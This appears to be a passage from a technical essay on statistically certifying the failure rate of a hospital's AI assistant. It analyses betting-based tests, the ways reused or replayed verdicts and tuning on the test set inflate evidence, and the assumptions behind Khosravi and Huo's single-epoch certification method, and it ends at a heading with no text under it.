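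Missing verdicts can distort the rate even more than wrong ones. In a smaller part of the same study, Bhardwaj and colleagues planned 2,000 missions with a Meta model as the first agent. It returned 1,365 unusable responses, nearly all of them empty. The first agent failed one of the 635 missions they could score, a rate of 0.16%. Counting every unusable response as a failure would raise the rate to 68%. They treat the lower figure as only descriptive, because a model that returns no text might well have failed the task. The hospital should decide before launch how to count an empty answer or a check that crashes.

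## Why each test result may be used only once

The hospital may train its assistant on every question it has answered, as long as the test counts each verdict only once, before the assistant learns from it. By the betting argument, a verdict is a valid trial if the model, the confidence score and the stake are all fixed before the verdict is known, however much the model has learned from earlier ones. A verdict counted a second time is already known, so it doesn't meet this condition.

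### Test first, then train

In test-then-train evaluation, each new case first tests the current model and only then joins the training data. Dawid (1984) set out a general approach to statistics along these lines in *Present Position and Potential Developments*. He called it "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". Under the prequential principle, an evaluator judges a forecasting method only by the forecasts it actually made and the outcomes that followed.

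*Prequential Analysis* compares this approach with cross-validation, in which the evaluator splits the data into parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others. Neither procedure uses a case to predict itself. But in cross-validation, two cases in different parts each help train the model that is tested on the other. This can't happen in a sequence, because each case can influence only the predictions for later cases.

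Blum, Kalai and Langford, in *Beating the Hold-Out* (1999), analysed a version called progressive validation. They set aside m cases, train a model on the rest, test it on the first of the m cases, add that case to the training data and retrain. The second case then tests the new model, and so on. The estimate is the share of the m cases that failed. They prove that it is as reliable, by the usual Hoeffding bound, as a test of one frozen model on m cases. The chance that the observed rate falls more than ε below the true average is at most

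e^(−2ε²m).

With 1,000 cases and a 5% chance of error, ε is about 3.9 percentage points.

The results aren't independent, because the model tested on case 50 depends on the first 49 cases. The proof requires only that case 50 be independent of that model. The bound on how far a single result can deviate from its expected value holds for any model, including whichever one the first 49 cases produced, so the bounds for successive cases can be multiplied together. For the same reason, the expected wealth in a betting test doesn't grow when the null hypothesis is true.

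Test-then-train also saves data. In Blum and colleagues' experiment, one of 1,000 yes-or-no features determined the label. The learner eliminated every feature that an example contradicted and predicted labels by a vote of the remaining features. Each example eliminates about half of the candidates, so the learner does little better than chance until it has seen about ten examples, and soon afterwards it is almost perfect. A learner that held out ten examples for testing did much worse than one that also trained on them after testing.

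This procedure estimates the average failure rate over the whole sequence of models, not the last one's rate. If a hospital's assistant failed 8% of the time for 500 questions and 2% for the next 500, the estimate would be near 5%, although the current version fails 2% of the time. When a model keeps improving, the average is higher than the current failure rate, which is the safer error, but after a bad update it is too low. Blum and colleagues release a model that picks one of the m versions at random for each question, so that the average is its true failure rate. A hospital is unlikely to do this, because it would have to keep using old versions. To certify the last version alone, it has to freeze that version and start a new test on the cases that arrive from then on.

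The average is more useful for choosing between training methods. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) studies this procedure under the name "rolling validation". Two learning methods receive the data one point at a time, and each uses its current model to predict the next point. For linear regression with squared error, and under conditions on how fast the two methods learn, the rolling score picks the better method with probability approaching 1 as more points arrive. The evaluator needs only the running total, the current model and the new point to update the score.

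### Thirty passes over 300 cases

Suppose the hospital has only 300 test cases, and the failure budget and the error level are both 5%. A frozen version of the assistant releases every answer and fails 12 cases, or 4%. The exact binomial upper bound on its failure rate is about 6.4%, which is above the failure budget, so the hospital can't issue a certificate. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would fail 12 or fewer of the 300 cases about 26% of the time.

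A betting test does no better. For an observed rate of 4%, the best constant stake is a fifth of the wealth, so that a pass multiplies the wealth by 0.96/0.95 and a failure by 0.8. After all 300 cases, the wealth is

(0.96/0.95)^288 · 0.8^12 ≈ 1.40,

far below the 20 that a certificate requires. Even this figure flatters the evidence, because the evaluator chose the stake after seeing the results.

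Suppose she runs the same 300 verdicts through the test again without resetting the wealth. Each pass multiplies the wealth by 1.40, whatever order the cases are in. After eight passes it is about 15. If the failures are spread evenly, it crosses 20 during the ninth pass, and after thirty passes it is about 25,000.

Exactly the same wealth would have come from 9,000 new cases with 360 failures. A model with a true failure rate of 4% needs about 2,660 fresh cases on average to be certified. Nine passes over 300 cases reach that number, with 2,700 rounds, but add no new cases.

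Reusing results also makes the stated error level meaningless. Suppose the evaluator fixes the stake at a fifth before she starts and allows up to thirty passes over the 300 cases. She will get a certificate whenever the cases contain 13 or fewer failures. A model that fails exactly 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of this, about seven times the stated error level.

### What the large number is evidence for

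Ville's inequality still holds during the replay, but it supports a different claim. From the second pass on, the record already contains the verdict on every case, so the conditional failure rate is 0 for 288 cases and 1 for the other 12. High wealth under a constant stake supports the claim that the average conditional rate over the rounds so far is below 5%. That claim is true, since the average over thirty passes is about 4%, but it describes only these 300 cases, and the evaluator could have learned it by dividing 12 by 300.

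She could make the number even larger by using the list of verdicts to stake everything on the 288 cases that passed and nothing on the 12 that failed. One more pass would multiply her wealth by 0.95^−288, or about 2.6 million. These bets are predictable in the formal sense, because she fixes each stake before the case runs again. Predictability therefore isn't enough to support a claim about other questions, and the cases must also be fresh.

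If the assistant's replies vary randomly between runs, rerunning the same 300 questions can produce new verdicts. These make the estimate of its failure rate on those questions more precise, but add no information about its failure rate on others.

Retraining between runs through the test set makes the problem worse. Suppose the hospital trains the assistant on the 12 failures, and the assistant memorises the corrected answers without otherwise changing. It now passes all 300 cases. If we start a new bet and stake half the wealth on each case, the wealth reaches 20 after 116 cases, even though the assistant fails on new questions as often as before.

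When patients repeat a question, the hospital should count each repeat, because the contract covers every released answer and patients, not the evaluator, decide how often each question comes up. If a logging fault enters the same question twice, however, the second entry is a replay.

In *Deadline-Valid Replay*, Gao compared ways of running Qwen2.5 language models under time limits, such as giving one quick answer or sampling several, by scoring stored outputs. The highest evidence score in any comparison was 3.675, against a threshold of 20, and it rested on the only 3 of 120 prompts where the two policies differed. Gao correctly left the difference uncertified. Three passes over the same 120 prompts, with the wealth carried over, would have raised the score to about 50 or more.

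### Sampling from a finite benchmark

Sometimes the evaluator wants a fact about a particular set of cases, such as the share of a benchmark's questions that the model fails. Statistics can then help only by letting her stop before checking every answer. She draws questions at random without replacement and adjusts the reference rate for each bet, as explained earlier.

*CELEUS* is designed for benchmarks on which each verdict is expensive, for example because a person has to grade the answer. The model first answers every question in the pool, and a smaller "surrogate" model guesses how each answer will be graded. In each round, the method gives every ungraded question some chance of selection, with higher chances where the guess is more likely to be wrong. It then draws one question, obtains the real verdict and computes

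S_t = (sum of known losses and remaining guesses)/N + (verdict − guess)/(N · q_t),

where N is the size of the pool and q_t is the chance with which the method picked that question.

The first term fills in missing results with the surrogate's guesses, and the second corrects for the errors in those guesses. A question with probability q of being selected contributes its error divided by Nq when it is selected, so its expected contribution is its error divided by N. The expected correction is therefore the total error of the remaining guesses divided by N. This makes the expected value of S_t, given the past, exactly the pool's average, however poor the surrogate is. The method then bets against each candidate value of that average, as in the confidence sequences described earlier. Poor guesses widen the resulting intervals but don't invalidate them.

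A claim about questions outside the pool needs a separate correction. In the experiments, half of the 5% error level covers the pool's average and the other half covers the gap between the pool and the population it came from. On each side, that gap adds

√(ln(2/0.025) / (2N)).

For a pool of 1,000 questions, the correction adds 4.7 percentage points on each side of the interval, and grading more of the pool never reduces it. The full interval can't shrink to a width of 5 points unless the pool has about 3,500 questions or the interval is cut off at 0 or 100%. The correction also assumes that the pool is a random sample of independent cases, which a benchmark assembled by hand may not be. For the 300 cases, it would add 8.5 points on each side. The exact binomial bound of 6.4% is much tighter because it uses the fact that failures are rare.

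The *CELEUS* experiments used six pairs of surrogate and target models on three benchmarks, with 50 runs for each pair. The table gives the median number of verdicts needed for an interval 5 points wide.

| Benchmark | Questions in the pool | Standard betting interval | New signal, no surrogate | New signal with surrogate and selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
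| MMLU (exam questions) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

Much of the saving appears before the surrogate is used. Avoiding repeats should save only about 7 to 11% of the verdicts at these sample sizes, so some other difference between the two constructions, perhaps in how they scale their bets, must account for most of that initial saving. The surrogate and the choice of questions then save a further 18 to 37%. All of these savings are in verdicts, because the target model still has to answer every question in the pool, so a hospital with an instant rule-based check would gain little.

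*CELEUS* also describes how results can be used twice within a single pass. Cer-Eval, an earlier method that two of the same researchers helped develop, builds its interval from groups of questions. Its theory assumes that the groups are fixed in advance, but the practical algorithm learns them from the same verdicts it uses to compute the interval. In a synthetic test with a nominal error level of 5%, Cer-Eval's final interval missed the true rate 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for *CELEUS*.

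### Tuning on the test set

A test set can also become less reliable even if no one counts the same result twice. Developers try a change, check the score on the test set, keep the change if the score went up, and try another. They test each version only once, but they used earlier scores on the same set to decide which changes to keep in it.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an extreme case in which a coin toss decided each label, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. The training and test sets each had 10,000 cases with 10,000 random attributes. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a simple vote. This classifier scored over 63% on both sets but about 50% on new data. Checking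 each attribute against the test set had leaked a little information about the test labels, and the vote added it up.

The more developers learn from a test set, the more harm reusing it can do. Dwork and colleagues prove that if everything the developers have learned from it fits into k bits, the probability of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most 2^k.

Suppose the hospital's developers submit up to ten successive versions to the same 0-failure test, stopping at the first success, and are told only "no certificate" after each failed attempt. The version they build after four refusals then doesn't depend on which questions failed. The ten tests behave like ten planned in advance, so dividing the error level by ten is enough, and each test needs 104 cases instead of 59. If the developers also see the number of failures or the failed questions, they can use that information to build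 the next version, and dividing by ten is no longer enough.

Dwork and colleagues' *reusable holdout* gives developers scores while limiting what they learn about the holdout set, a test set kept apart from training. The developers can access the holdout set only through a program called Thresholdout. When they ask for a model's score, the program compares its score on the training data with its score on the holdout set. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training score, and the developers learn only that the scores are close. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

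With this program, the simulated analyst no longer overfitted the holdout set. In a second simulation, where 20 attributes carried information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, if an adversary knows the true distribution, no efficient method can answer more queries than about the square of the holdout set's size.

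A certificate that relies on the proven guarantee needs a very large holdout set. For 100 queries with answers accurate to 5 percentage points, a 5% chance of any larger error and a budget of one instance of overfitting, the constants in the theorem require about 5.5 million cases. Using a separate fresh batch for each query would give the same accuracy with about 166,000 cases in total. Dwork and colleagues say that the values needed for the proof are not meant for direct use, and they ran their simulations with lower ones, including a threshold of 4 points. Reported scores could then be off by as much as 4 points, which is too imprecise for a 5% limit on the failure rate, since a reported rate of 3% might really be 7%.

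In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) instead limit the feedback from competition leaderboards. Their algorithm shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set step, and rounds the score to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old best, so participants can't exploit small chance differences. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, a participant's score can improve only a limited number of times, which limits how much anyone can learn about the hidden labels.

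After k submissions to a test set of n cases, the Ladder leaderboard's error is at most of order (log k / n)^(1/3), up to a further logarithmic factor in n. The worst-case error of the method used by the competition host Kaggle grows with √k. With its constants included, the Ladder's bound still allows an error of about 15 percentage points for 10,000 cases and 100 submissions, at a 5% error level. The Ladder also tracks only the best score so far, which suits a competition better than a safety decision about one particular version.

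Blum and Hardt also tested their algorithm on submissions from a real Kaggle competition, where they found little overfitting to begin with. Ordinary reuse may therefore do much less harm than a deliberate attack. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who has looked at a test set a few dozen times, but it doesn't give her a certificate at a stated error level.

*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases sufficient for the Ladder to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so ten accounts may require ten times as many cases. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a method that gives only yes-or-no answers and can test a wider class of hypotheses than the reusable holdout. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that a sharper analysis by Bassily and others extended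 the reusable holdout's guarantee to more kinds of query.

### When one pass is enough

For a betting test on a stream, one pass over the cases supports a valid certificate under these conditions:

- The hospital fixes the model, the confidence score and the stake before it learns the verdict. Khosravi and Huo met this condition in their live runs by drawing 100 unseen questions between updates, although they later lengthened the streams with replays.
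- The test counts each verdict once, and the case joins the training data only afterwards.
- The verdict has not reached the model or the score by another route, such as a leaked answer key or a developer who tuned on the same questions.
- The evaluator decides which cases to exclude by a rule that doesn't use their verdicts.
- The cases come from the traffic that the certificate is about. If they come from a question bank, the evaluator draws them at random, and a claim about other questions includes an allowance for the size of the bank.

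These conditions make any certificate the hospital obtains valid, but the hospital also needs enough cases to obtain one. If the model fails 4% of the time, 300 cases are about a ninth of the number needed on average, and the hospital can get the rest only by adding new questions.

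## Single-epoch sufficiency and the conditions it needs

Even with fresh data, a certificate describes only the rounds before it, but the hospital wants to act on it in later rounds. Khosravi and Huo show that the hospital may do so indefinitely if the failure rate never rises near the frontier, which is the most permissive safe release threshold. The evidence can then accumulate from launch without ever restarting.

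### The algorithm

Before launch, the hospital fixes a grid of m release thresholds. Khosravi and Huo use 15. A low score means high confidence, so threshold q releases every answer with a score of q or less, and a higher threshold is more permissive. The program runs a separate bet for each threshold, starting with a wealth of 1. Each bet has its own error level,

δ_q = δ/(2m),

and the threshold earns a certificate when its wealth reaches 1/δ_q. With 15 thresholds and δ = 5%, that is 600. (The earlier figure of 493 belongs to the first epoch of the version with resets.) The 15 error levels add up to only half of δ, so the hospital could lower the requirement to 300 and still stay within δ.

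Each round then runs as follows:

1. A question arrives, and the current model answers it and assigns a confidence score.
2. The assistant releases the answer if the score is at or below the deployed threshold. Until some threshold has a certificate, it releases nothing.
3. The verifier checks the answer, whether or not the assistant released it.
4. The program updates the wealth of every threshold that would have released the answer, using that threshold's current bet.
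5. The program certifies any threshold whose wealth has reached 600, and deploys the most permissive certified threshold from the next round onwards.
6. Only now may the hospital use the verdict to update the model or the score.

The program never cancels a certificate, so the deployed threshold can only become more permissive.

Suppose three of the 15 thresholds have the constant failure rates below. The last two columns show roughly how many questions the hospital needs on average with Khosravi and Huo's running-average bet and with the best constant stake, respectively.

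| Threshold | Answers released | Failure rate among them | Questions, running-average bet | Questions, best stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 1% | 9,100 | 650 |
| Middle | 70% | 3% | 21,000 | 1,900 |
| Release everything | 100% | 8% | At most a 1 in 600 chance of a certificate | At most a 1 in 600 chance of a certificate |

If the middle threshold is the most permissive safe one on the grid, it is the frontier. With the running-average bet, the assistant releases no answers for about 9,100 questions, then releases 40% of them, and reaches 70% after about 21,000 questions. Other thresholds on the grid would add intermediate steps. Khosravi and Huo shorten the initial wait by starting the bets before launch on calibration cases. This is sound only if those cases are fresh, so the hospital can't reuse the cases it used to fit the confidence score.

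### The corollary and a short proof

Write r_t(q) for the probability that an answer released at threshold q in round t fails, given everything seen before that round. Write q*_t for the frontier in round t. The slack ξ_t limits how much the failure rate can rise from one round to the next, at any threshold near the frontier:

r_{t+1}(q) ≤ r_t(q) + ξ_t.

Exact stability means that ξ_t is zero in every round. Corollary D.10 of Khosravi and Huo states that a single epoch then suffices and certificates are permanent. Under the same corollary, the number of answers lost, compared with an ideal rule that is always given the frontier, does not grow with time.

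The proof of permanence needs only a few lines. The frontier threshold is safe in round t, so under exact stability

r_{t+1}(q*_t) ≤ r_t(q*_t) ≤ α.

The old frontier is therefore still safe in round t + 1. The new frontier is the most permissive safe threshold in that round, so it can't be lower than the old one. Now take a threshold q that earned its certificate in round s, when it was safe. In every later round t,

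q ≤ q*_s ≤ q*_t.

If stricter thresholds never have higher failure rates than more permissive ones, q is still safe in round t.

Khosravi and Huo derive the corollary from a more general result, Theorem D.9:

q*_{t+1} ≥ q*_t − ξ_t/κ − Δq.

κ is the slope of the failure-rate curve near the frontier, and Δq is the largest gap between neighbouring thresholds. Even with zero slack, this inequality allows the frontier to fall by one grid step in every round, so it doesn't prove the corollary by itself. The direct argument proves the corollary without using the slope or any assumption about the quality of the score.

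Their proof also describes the wealth as a supermartingale after the threshold has become safe. This is a slip, because bets on a safe threshold have fair or favourable odds, so the expected wealth can't fall. It is harmless because permanence doesn't depend on the wealth after certification.

Exact stability constrains only thresholds near the frontier. If the middle threshold's rate stays at 3%, the strict threshold's rate may rise from 1% to 2.9% without affecting the argument. The condition is still very demanding near the frontier, because the rates are conditional on everything known before the round and may not rise even slightly or briefly.

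### What each premise does

The corollary rests on several assumptions, and only some of them are needed to make certificates permanent.

| Premise | Job | Needed for permanent certificates? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Stops bets on an unsafe threshold from having favourable odds | Yes |
| Nested thresholds with monotone risk | Makes every threshold up to the frontier safe | Yes |
| Near-frontier stability with zero slack | Stops the frontier from falling | Yes |
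| Local slope | Converts a rise in the failure rate into a distance that the frontier can move | No |
| Score calibration | Allows the hospital to estimate the frontier from the confidence score | No |
| Positive chance of release | Ensures that a failure rate among released answers exists | Only in this technical sense |
| Safe-side margin | Limits the wait for each certificate | No, but the fixed loss of answers depends on it |

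The second premise is that the thresholds are nested and the risk is monotone. Thresholds on a single score are automatically nested, because a more permissive one releases everything that a stricter one does. Monotone risk is the assumption that the failure rate never falls as the threshold becomes more permissive, and whether it holds depends on the model's mistakes.

Khosravi and Huo obtain monotone risk from a one-time isotonic calibration, which fits failure rates on held-out cases with a curve that never falls as the score rises. This supports the monotonicity assumption for the model at the time of calibration, but the hospital's weekly updates can violate it later, even if the frontier stays stable.

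Suppose the strict threshold releases 40% of answers, of which 1% fail, and the most permissive one releases all answers, of which 4.6% fail. The most permissive threshold is safe, so it is the frontier, but only the strict one has been certified so far. An update then lowers the overall failure rate to 4.2% but shifts failures towards the confident answers, raising the strict threshold's rate to 6%. Exact stability allows this, because the failure rate at the frontier has fallen. Yet the hospital is still releasing answers at the strict threshold, whose certificate no longer holds after the update. After every update, it would need to check the order of the failure rates across thresholds as well as their level.

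### Three layers of protection

Khosravi and Huo separate their safety result into three layers, which need increasingly strong assumptions.

The first layer is the validity of each e-process. While a threshold is unsafe, the wealth of its e-process is a supermartingale and has at most a 1 in 600 chance of reaching 600. This requires only predictability, so it holds even if the confidence score is badly calibrated and the model deteriorates.

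The second layer, Theorem C.1, rules out false certificates except with probability δ. Khosravi and Huo attach the same condition to both of the theorem's claims. One is that no threshold gets a certificate before the first round in which it is safe. The proof of this claim is the one Trakas and colleagues use for their robot controllers, with the error levels summed over the thresholds, and it does not require stability.

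The other claim is that the deployed threshold never exceeds the current frontier:

P(q_t ≤ q*_t for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

Khosravi and Huo can infer "safe now" from "safe at some point" only if the frontier never falls. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which monitors systems that answer from retrieved documents, more clearly separates the original safety result from its extension to later queries. Each certificate is valid for the batch of cases it is based on, and applying it to later queries requires a separate assumption.

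The third layer, Theorem 5.1, bounds the realised share of failures among released answers. If the deployed threshold is safe in every round, that share can exceed α only by chance. The proof limits the excess by stitching, using one bet for each stretch in which the number of released answers doubles. Stretch k, counting from zero, gets an error level of δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)).

The constants the theorem does not specify can be worked out from its proof. At δ = 5%, the margin after 1,000 released answers is almost the same as the stitched formula's 6.2 percentage points, and after 10,000 it is 2.1 points.

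A certificate can keep the first layer's protection and the first claim of Theorem C.1 while losing everything else. This happened in the stream Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed, where a certificate remained in force through 340 consecutive failures.

### How large the fixed loss can be

The corollary's claim about lost answers depends on how far each safe threshold's failure rate is below the budget. Under exact stability, Khosravi and Huo bound the total loss by a sum over the safe thresholds of

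4,096 · log(2m/δ) / η²,

where η is the share of answers that the threshold releases multiplied by the gap between its failure rate and the budget. The bound doesn't increase with time, which makes it a one-off cost.

For the middle threshold in the example, η is 70% of 2 percentage points, or 1.4 points. With 15 thresholds and δ = 5%, that threshold alone contributes about 134 million answers to the bound. The table shows a wait of about 21,000 questions, during which the ideal rule would release about 14,700 answers. The bound shows that the loss is finite, but the hospital can't use it for planning.

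If the gap is zero, the loss can be infinite. A threshold with a failure rate of exactly 5% counts as safe, so the ideal rule uses it. But the hospital's bet on it has no edge, so the threshold has at most a 1 in 600 chance of ever earning a certificate. The hospital would almost certainly fall further behind the ideal rule in every round, even though exact stability holds. Khosravi and Huo exclude this case by assuming a safe-side margin, a strictly positive gap at every safe threshold, though the corollary leaves this assumption implicit.

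### A frontier that drops at almost no slack

Exact stability is unlikely to hold for long in a model that changes every week. In Khosravi and Huo's own live run on maths problems, the estimated frontier dropped three times. They therefore extend the result to positive slack. Let B_T be the total slack over T rounds and D_T the number of times the frontier drops. Theorem 5.5 uses the bound

D_T ≤ B_T/κ,

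so if the total slack stays finite, the number of drops does too.

This bound doesn't seem to follow from Theorem D.9. Suppose the hospital runs the assistant on two servers that take questions in turn, and the two installations differ very slightly. At a release threshold of 0.6, answers from the first server fail 5.01% of the time and answers from the second fail exactly 5% of the time. The thresholds on the grid are 0.1 apart, and the failure rate rises by one percentage point for each 0.1 of threshold, so the slope κ is 0.1.

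On the second server's rounds, the threshold 0.6 is safe and is the frontier. On the first server's rounds, 0.6 is unsafe by a hundredth of a percentage point, and the frontier is 0.5. The frontier therefore drops every second round, or 499 times in 1,000 rounds, with a slack of 0.0001 each time. The total slack is about 0.05, and dividing it by the slope gives about 0.5, so according to the bound the frontier should never have dropped.

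The grid causes the discrepancy. The exact point at which the failure rate crosses 5% moves only from 0.6 to 0.599, but rounding down to the nearest grid point turns this into a fall of 0.1. Theorem D.9 allows for rounding with its extra Δq in each round. Added up over T rounds, it limits the frontier's total downward movement to

B_T/κ + (T − 1)Δq.

In the example this is about 100, well above the actual 49.9. The bound on the number of drops omits the second term. It also treats a distance as a count, although the number of drops also depends on the grid step size.

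The total slack can even be finite while the drops go on forever. Suppose the first server's excess over 5% halves each time it answers a question, from 0.01 points to 0.005, 0.0025 and so on. All the rises add up to less than 0.02 points, but the frontier still drops every second round.

This version also contradicts the claim that the ratio of the hospital's releases to the ideal rule's approaches one whenever the total slack is finite. The ideal rule uses 0.6 on every second question. The hospital almost certainly never certifies 0.6, because the failure rate at 0.6 is never below 5%. If a tenth of answers have scores between 0.5 and 0.6, the hospital releases about 50 fewer answers per 1,000 questions than the ideal rule, indefinitely.

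A weaker bound still holds for the number of times the frontier falls by two or more steps at once. On an evenly spaced grid, such a fall requires the exact crossing point to move by more than one step, which takes a slack of more than κΔq. There are therefore fewer than B_T/(κΔq) such falls. In the example, each one would require the failure rate to rise by more than one percentage point.

The servers' alternation harms nobody, since the failure rate never exceeds the budget by more than a hundredth of a point. The counterexample undermines Khosravi and Huo's accounting of drops and lost answers, but safety under positive slack remains a separate question.

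### Epoch boundaries that exist only in the proof

To handle positive slack, Khosravi and Huo divide the stream wherever the frontier drops, and they call these boundaries "analysis-only". The frontier never drops within a piece, so the short proof above applies to each one.

Such boundaries provide no guarantee for a program that doesn't reset at them. In the proof, every threshold enters a new piece with a wealth of 1 and no certificate, whereas the single-epoch program carries over both its wealth and its certificates. In the earlier example, an update raises the failure rate from 1% to 20% after 1,000 rounds. The proof considers a new bet that starts at round 1,001 and is unlikely to certify the threshold. But the program certified that threshold hundreds of rounds earlier, so it continues to release answers that fail 20% of the time.

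The hospital also cannot restart its program at exactly the right moments, because a drop is a change in conditional failure rates, which nobody observes. If the hospital knew those rates, it would not need a test. It can restart on a schedule fixed in advance, but that is a different algorithm and gives up certificates at each restart.

For the program that runs in a single epoch, dividing the stream in the analysis shows only that each certified threshold was probably safe at some point. A further condition must limit how unsafe the threshold can have become since then.

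### An allowance for drift

Theorem 5.1 includes a drift allowance, ν, that should fill this gap, but as written, the proof doesn't seem to use it. The proof applies the allowance in rounds where the deployed threshold is at or below the frontier, but monotone risk already keeps the failure rate within the budget in those rounds. The allowance is needed in rounds where the frontier has fallen below the deployed threshold, and the proof excludes these by relying on Theorem C.1, which assumes that the frontier doesn't fall.

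A small change repairs the argument for a single epoch. Let a be the most by which the failure rate of a once-safe threshold can later exceed the budget. By the first claim of Theorem C.1, which needs no stability, every deployed threshold has probably been safe at some point. Its current failure rate is then at most α + a. The argument of the third layer now works with α + a in place of α, so with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the realised failure rate among released answers satisfies

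R_T ≤ α + a + the usual margin, for every T.

This version needs no epoch boundaries and no count of drops. It does need a trustworthy value for a.

One possible allowance is Khosravi and Huo's total slack. If the total slack is small enough that a once-safe threshold stays in the region where the stability assumption applies, the threshold's failure rate can never exceed the budget by more than that total. This allowance can be larger than necessary, because rises add to the total and falls never reduce it. In the example with two servers and a constant difference, the total slack reaches about 5 percentage points after 1,000 rounds, while the largest excess is 0.01 points, so the hospital does better to limit the excess directly.

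If the contract allows a failure rate of no more than 5%, the hospital can test against a lower budget and keep the difference as a buffer, as Trakas and colleagues do for their robots. With a buffer of 2 points, it would test against 3%. For an assistant that fails 2% of the time, releases every answer and has only one threshold, this raises the average number of cases needed for certification with the best stake from 247 to about 1,540. With a buffer of 3 points, the budget would equal this assistant's failure rate, leaving no margin to certify.

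### Conditions from strongest to weakest

**A frozen model and a fixed population.** If the model, the score and the verifier never change and each question is drawn independently from the same population, every failure rate is constant, so exact stability holds. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) works in a closely related setting. It controls risk on a fixed distribution, though its calibration data may come from a different one, in which case it uses weights to correct for the difference. Its thresholds move in only one direction, which a running minimum enforces if necessary.

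A fixed frontier would also let the hospital avoid dividing the error level among 15 thresholds. It could order the thresholds from strict to permissive, as in fixed sequence testing, and certify each one only after all the stricter ones have qualified. A false certificate would then require the first unsafe threshold's wealth to reach 1/δ, so each threshold would need a wealth of only 20 instead of 600. If the frontier can move, the first unsafe threshold may change over time, and this argument no longer covers every possible error.

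Freezing the model is not enough if the questions change. If night-time questions are easy and daytime questions are hard, the frontier drops every morning. Even a fixed question bank can fail the condition when the evaluator draws without replacement. If 45 of 1,000 answers would fail and only 15 of those failures turn up in the first 500 questions, the failure rate on the rest is 6%, compared with 4.5% for the whole bank.

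Exact stability allows the model to change as long as no update raises the failure rate near the frontier. Steady improvement in overall accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because an update can improve accuracy mostly by fixing answers that the assistant withholds and still raise the failure rate at the frontier, for example from 4.9% to 5.1%.

The hospital could compare the two versions before each update. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) develops tests to certify that an update has not made a model worse. A finite test can confirm a clear improvement, but it can't tell an unchanged failure rate from a minute increase, so it can't certify exact stability, which rules out any increase. When the questions change, the comparison also has no fixed target, but according to the paper, a test can still certify a weighted average of the differences over the period tested.

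A certificate can be permanent even if rates rise, as long as no threshold that has been safe ever goes above the 5% budget. For example, the frontier threshold's rate may go from 1% to 4.9% and back. This condition is weaker than exact stability, and it is all that the short proof uses. It is also the more natural premise for an evaluator because it refers to the budget itself. However, it is fragile for thresholds close to the budget, and the two servers with rates of 5% and 5.01% violate it.

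**Bounded drift with a declared allowance.** The hospital may accept that a certified threshold sometimes exceeds the budget if it can limit the excess. An allowance of 0.01 points then covers the alternating servers. But an update that raises the failure rate from 1% to 20% exceeds any allowance that a hospital with a 5% limit could use. Past verdicts can't rule out such an update, so the hospital has to base the allowance on knowledge of the update process or on tests of each new version before it goes live.

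A method that can abstain can control an average even with no limit on drift. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) does this for prediction sets, which give a range of values for the next observation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average probability of a miss stays at or below α at every time, under arbitrary shifts. The method keeps a cautious upper estimate of the accumulated misses and issues a bounded set in round t only if one more miss would leave this estimate below αt. Otherwise it abstains, which adds nothing to the estimate while αt keeps growing.

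The average includes rounds where the method abstains, so the same approach would not satisfy the hospital's contract, which counts only released answers. Withholding more answers would not lower the failure rate among those already released.

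## How the single-epoch method fared in experiments

The theorems limit false certificates whatever the model does, but they don't show whether real updates keep a certified threshold safe. Khosravi and Huo tested their method on 740 streams in three experiments and reported no violations. But most rounds in the first two experiments replayed stored verdicts, and on some streams the method never released an answer.

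### Eight benchmarks

The largest experiment used eight question sets from medicine, finance, law, science and mathematics. For each question, a small model produced five answers, and the confidence score depended mainly on how much the answers agreed. Khosravi and Huo calibrated the score on a fifth of the questions and used the rest for testing. They ran each question set at six failure budgets from 5% to 30%, with ten replications each, or 480 streams in total.

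Here a violation means that the running failure rate among released answers exceeded the budget after a burn-in of 500 released answers. The single-epoch method had no violations in 480 streams. NEX-Conf, a conformal method designed for data that aren't exchangeable, had 142. Conformal risk control had no violations either, but it released nothing in 26 of the 48 combinations of benchmark and budget.

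The table shows the strictest budget at which Khosravi and Huo's method released any answers on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Test questions | Failure rate, all answers | Strictest budget with releases | Answers released | Failure rate among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,055 | 5.0% | 5% | 71.7% | 2.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 938 | 10.0% | 10% | 56.2% | 7.8% |
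| MedNLI (clinical notes) | 1,422 | 21.0% | 10% | 19.4% | 6.5% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 1,018 | 31.5% | 15% | 29.4% | 11.4% |
| TAT-QA (finance) | 565 | 25.7% | 15% | 45.7% | 8.2% |
| PubMedQA (biomedical papers) | 800 | 23.9% | 20% | 63.5% | 15.1% |
| HEAD-QA (health licensing exams) | 1,100 | 26.0% | 20% | 62.2% | 16.2% |
| CaseHOLD (law) | 2,880 | 34.0% | 20% | 23.2% | 14.4% |

At the hospital's 5% limit, the method released answers only on school mathematics and none on the four medical benchmarks, so a hospital using these models would have had a safe assistant that answered no medical questions.

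The method released nothing in 15 of the 48 combinations, so 150 of the 480 streams could not have produced a violation. Khosravi and Huo call these refusals correct because no threshold was safe. NEX-Conf kept releasing answers at such strict budgets, and probably had most of its violations there. At the one budget per benchmark that they chose for their main comparison, NEX-Conf had only 5 violations in 80 streams.

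### Thirty passes over each benchmark

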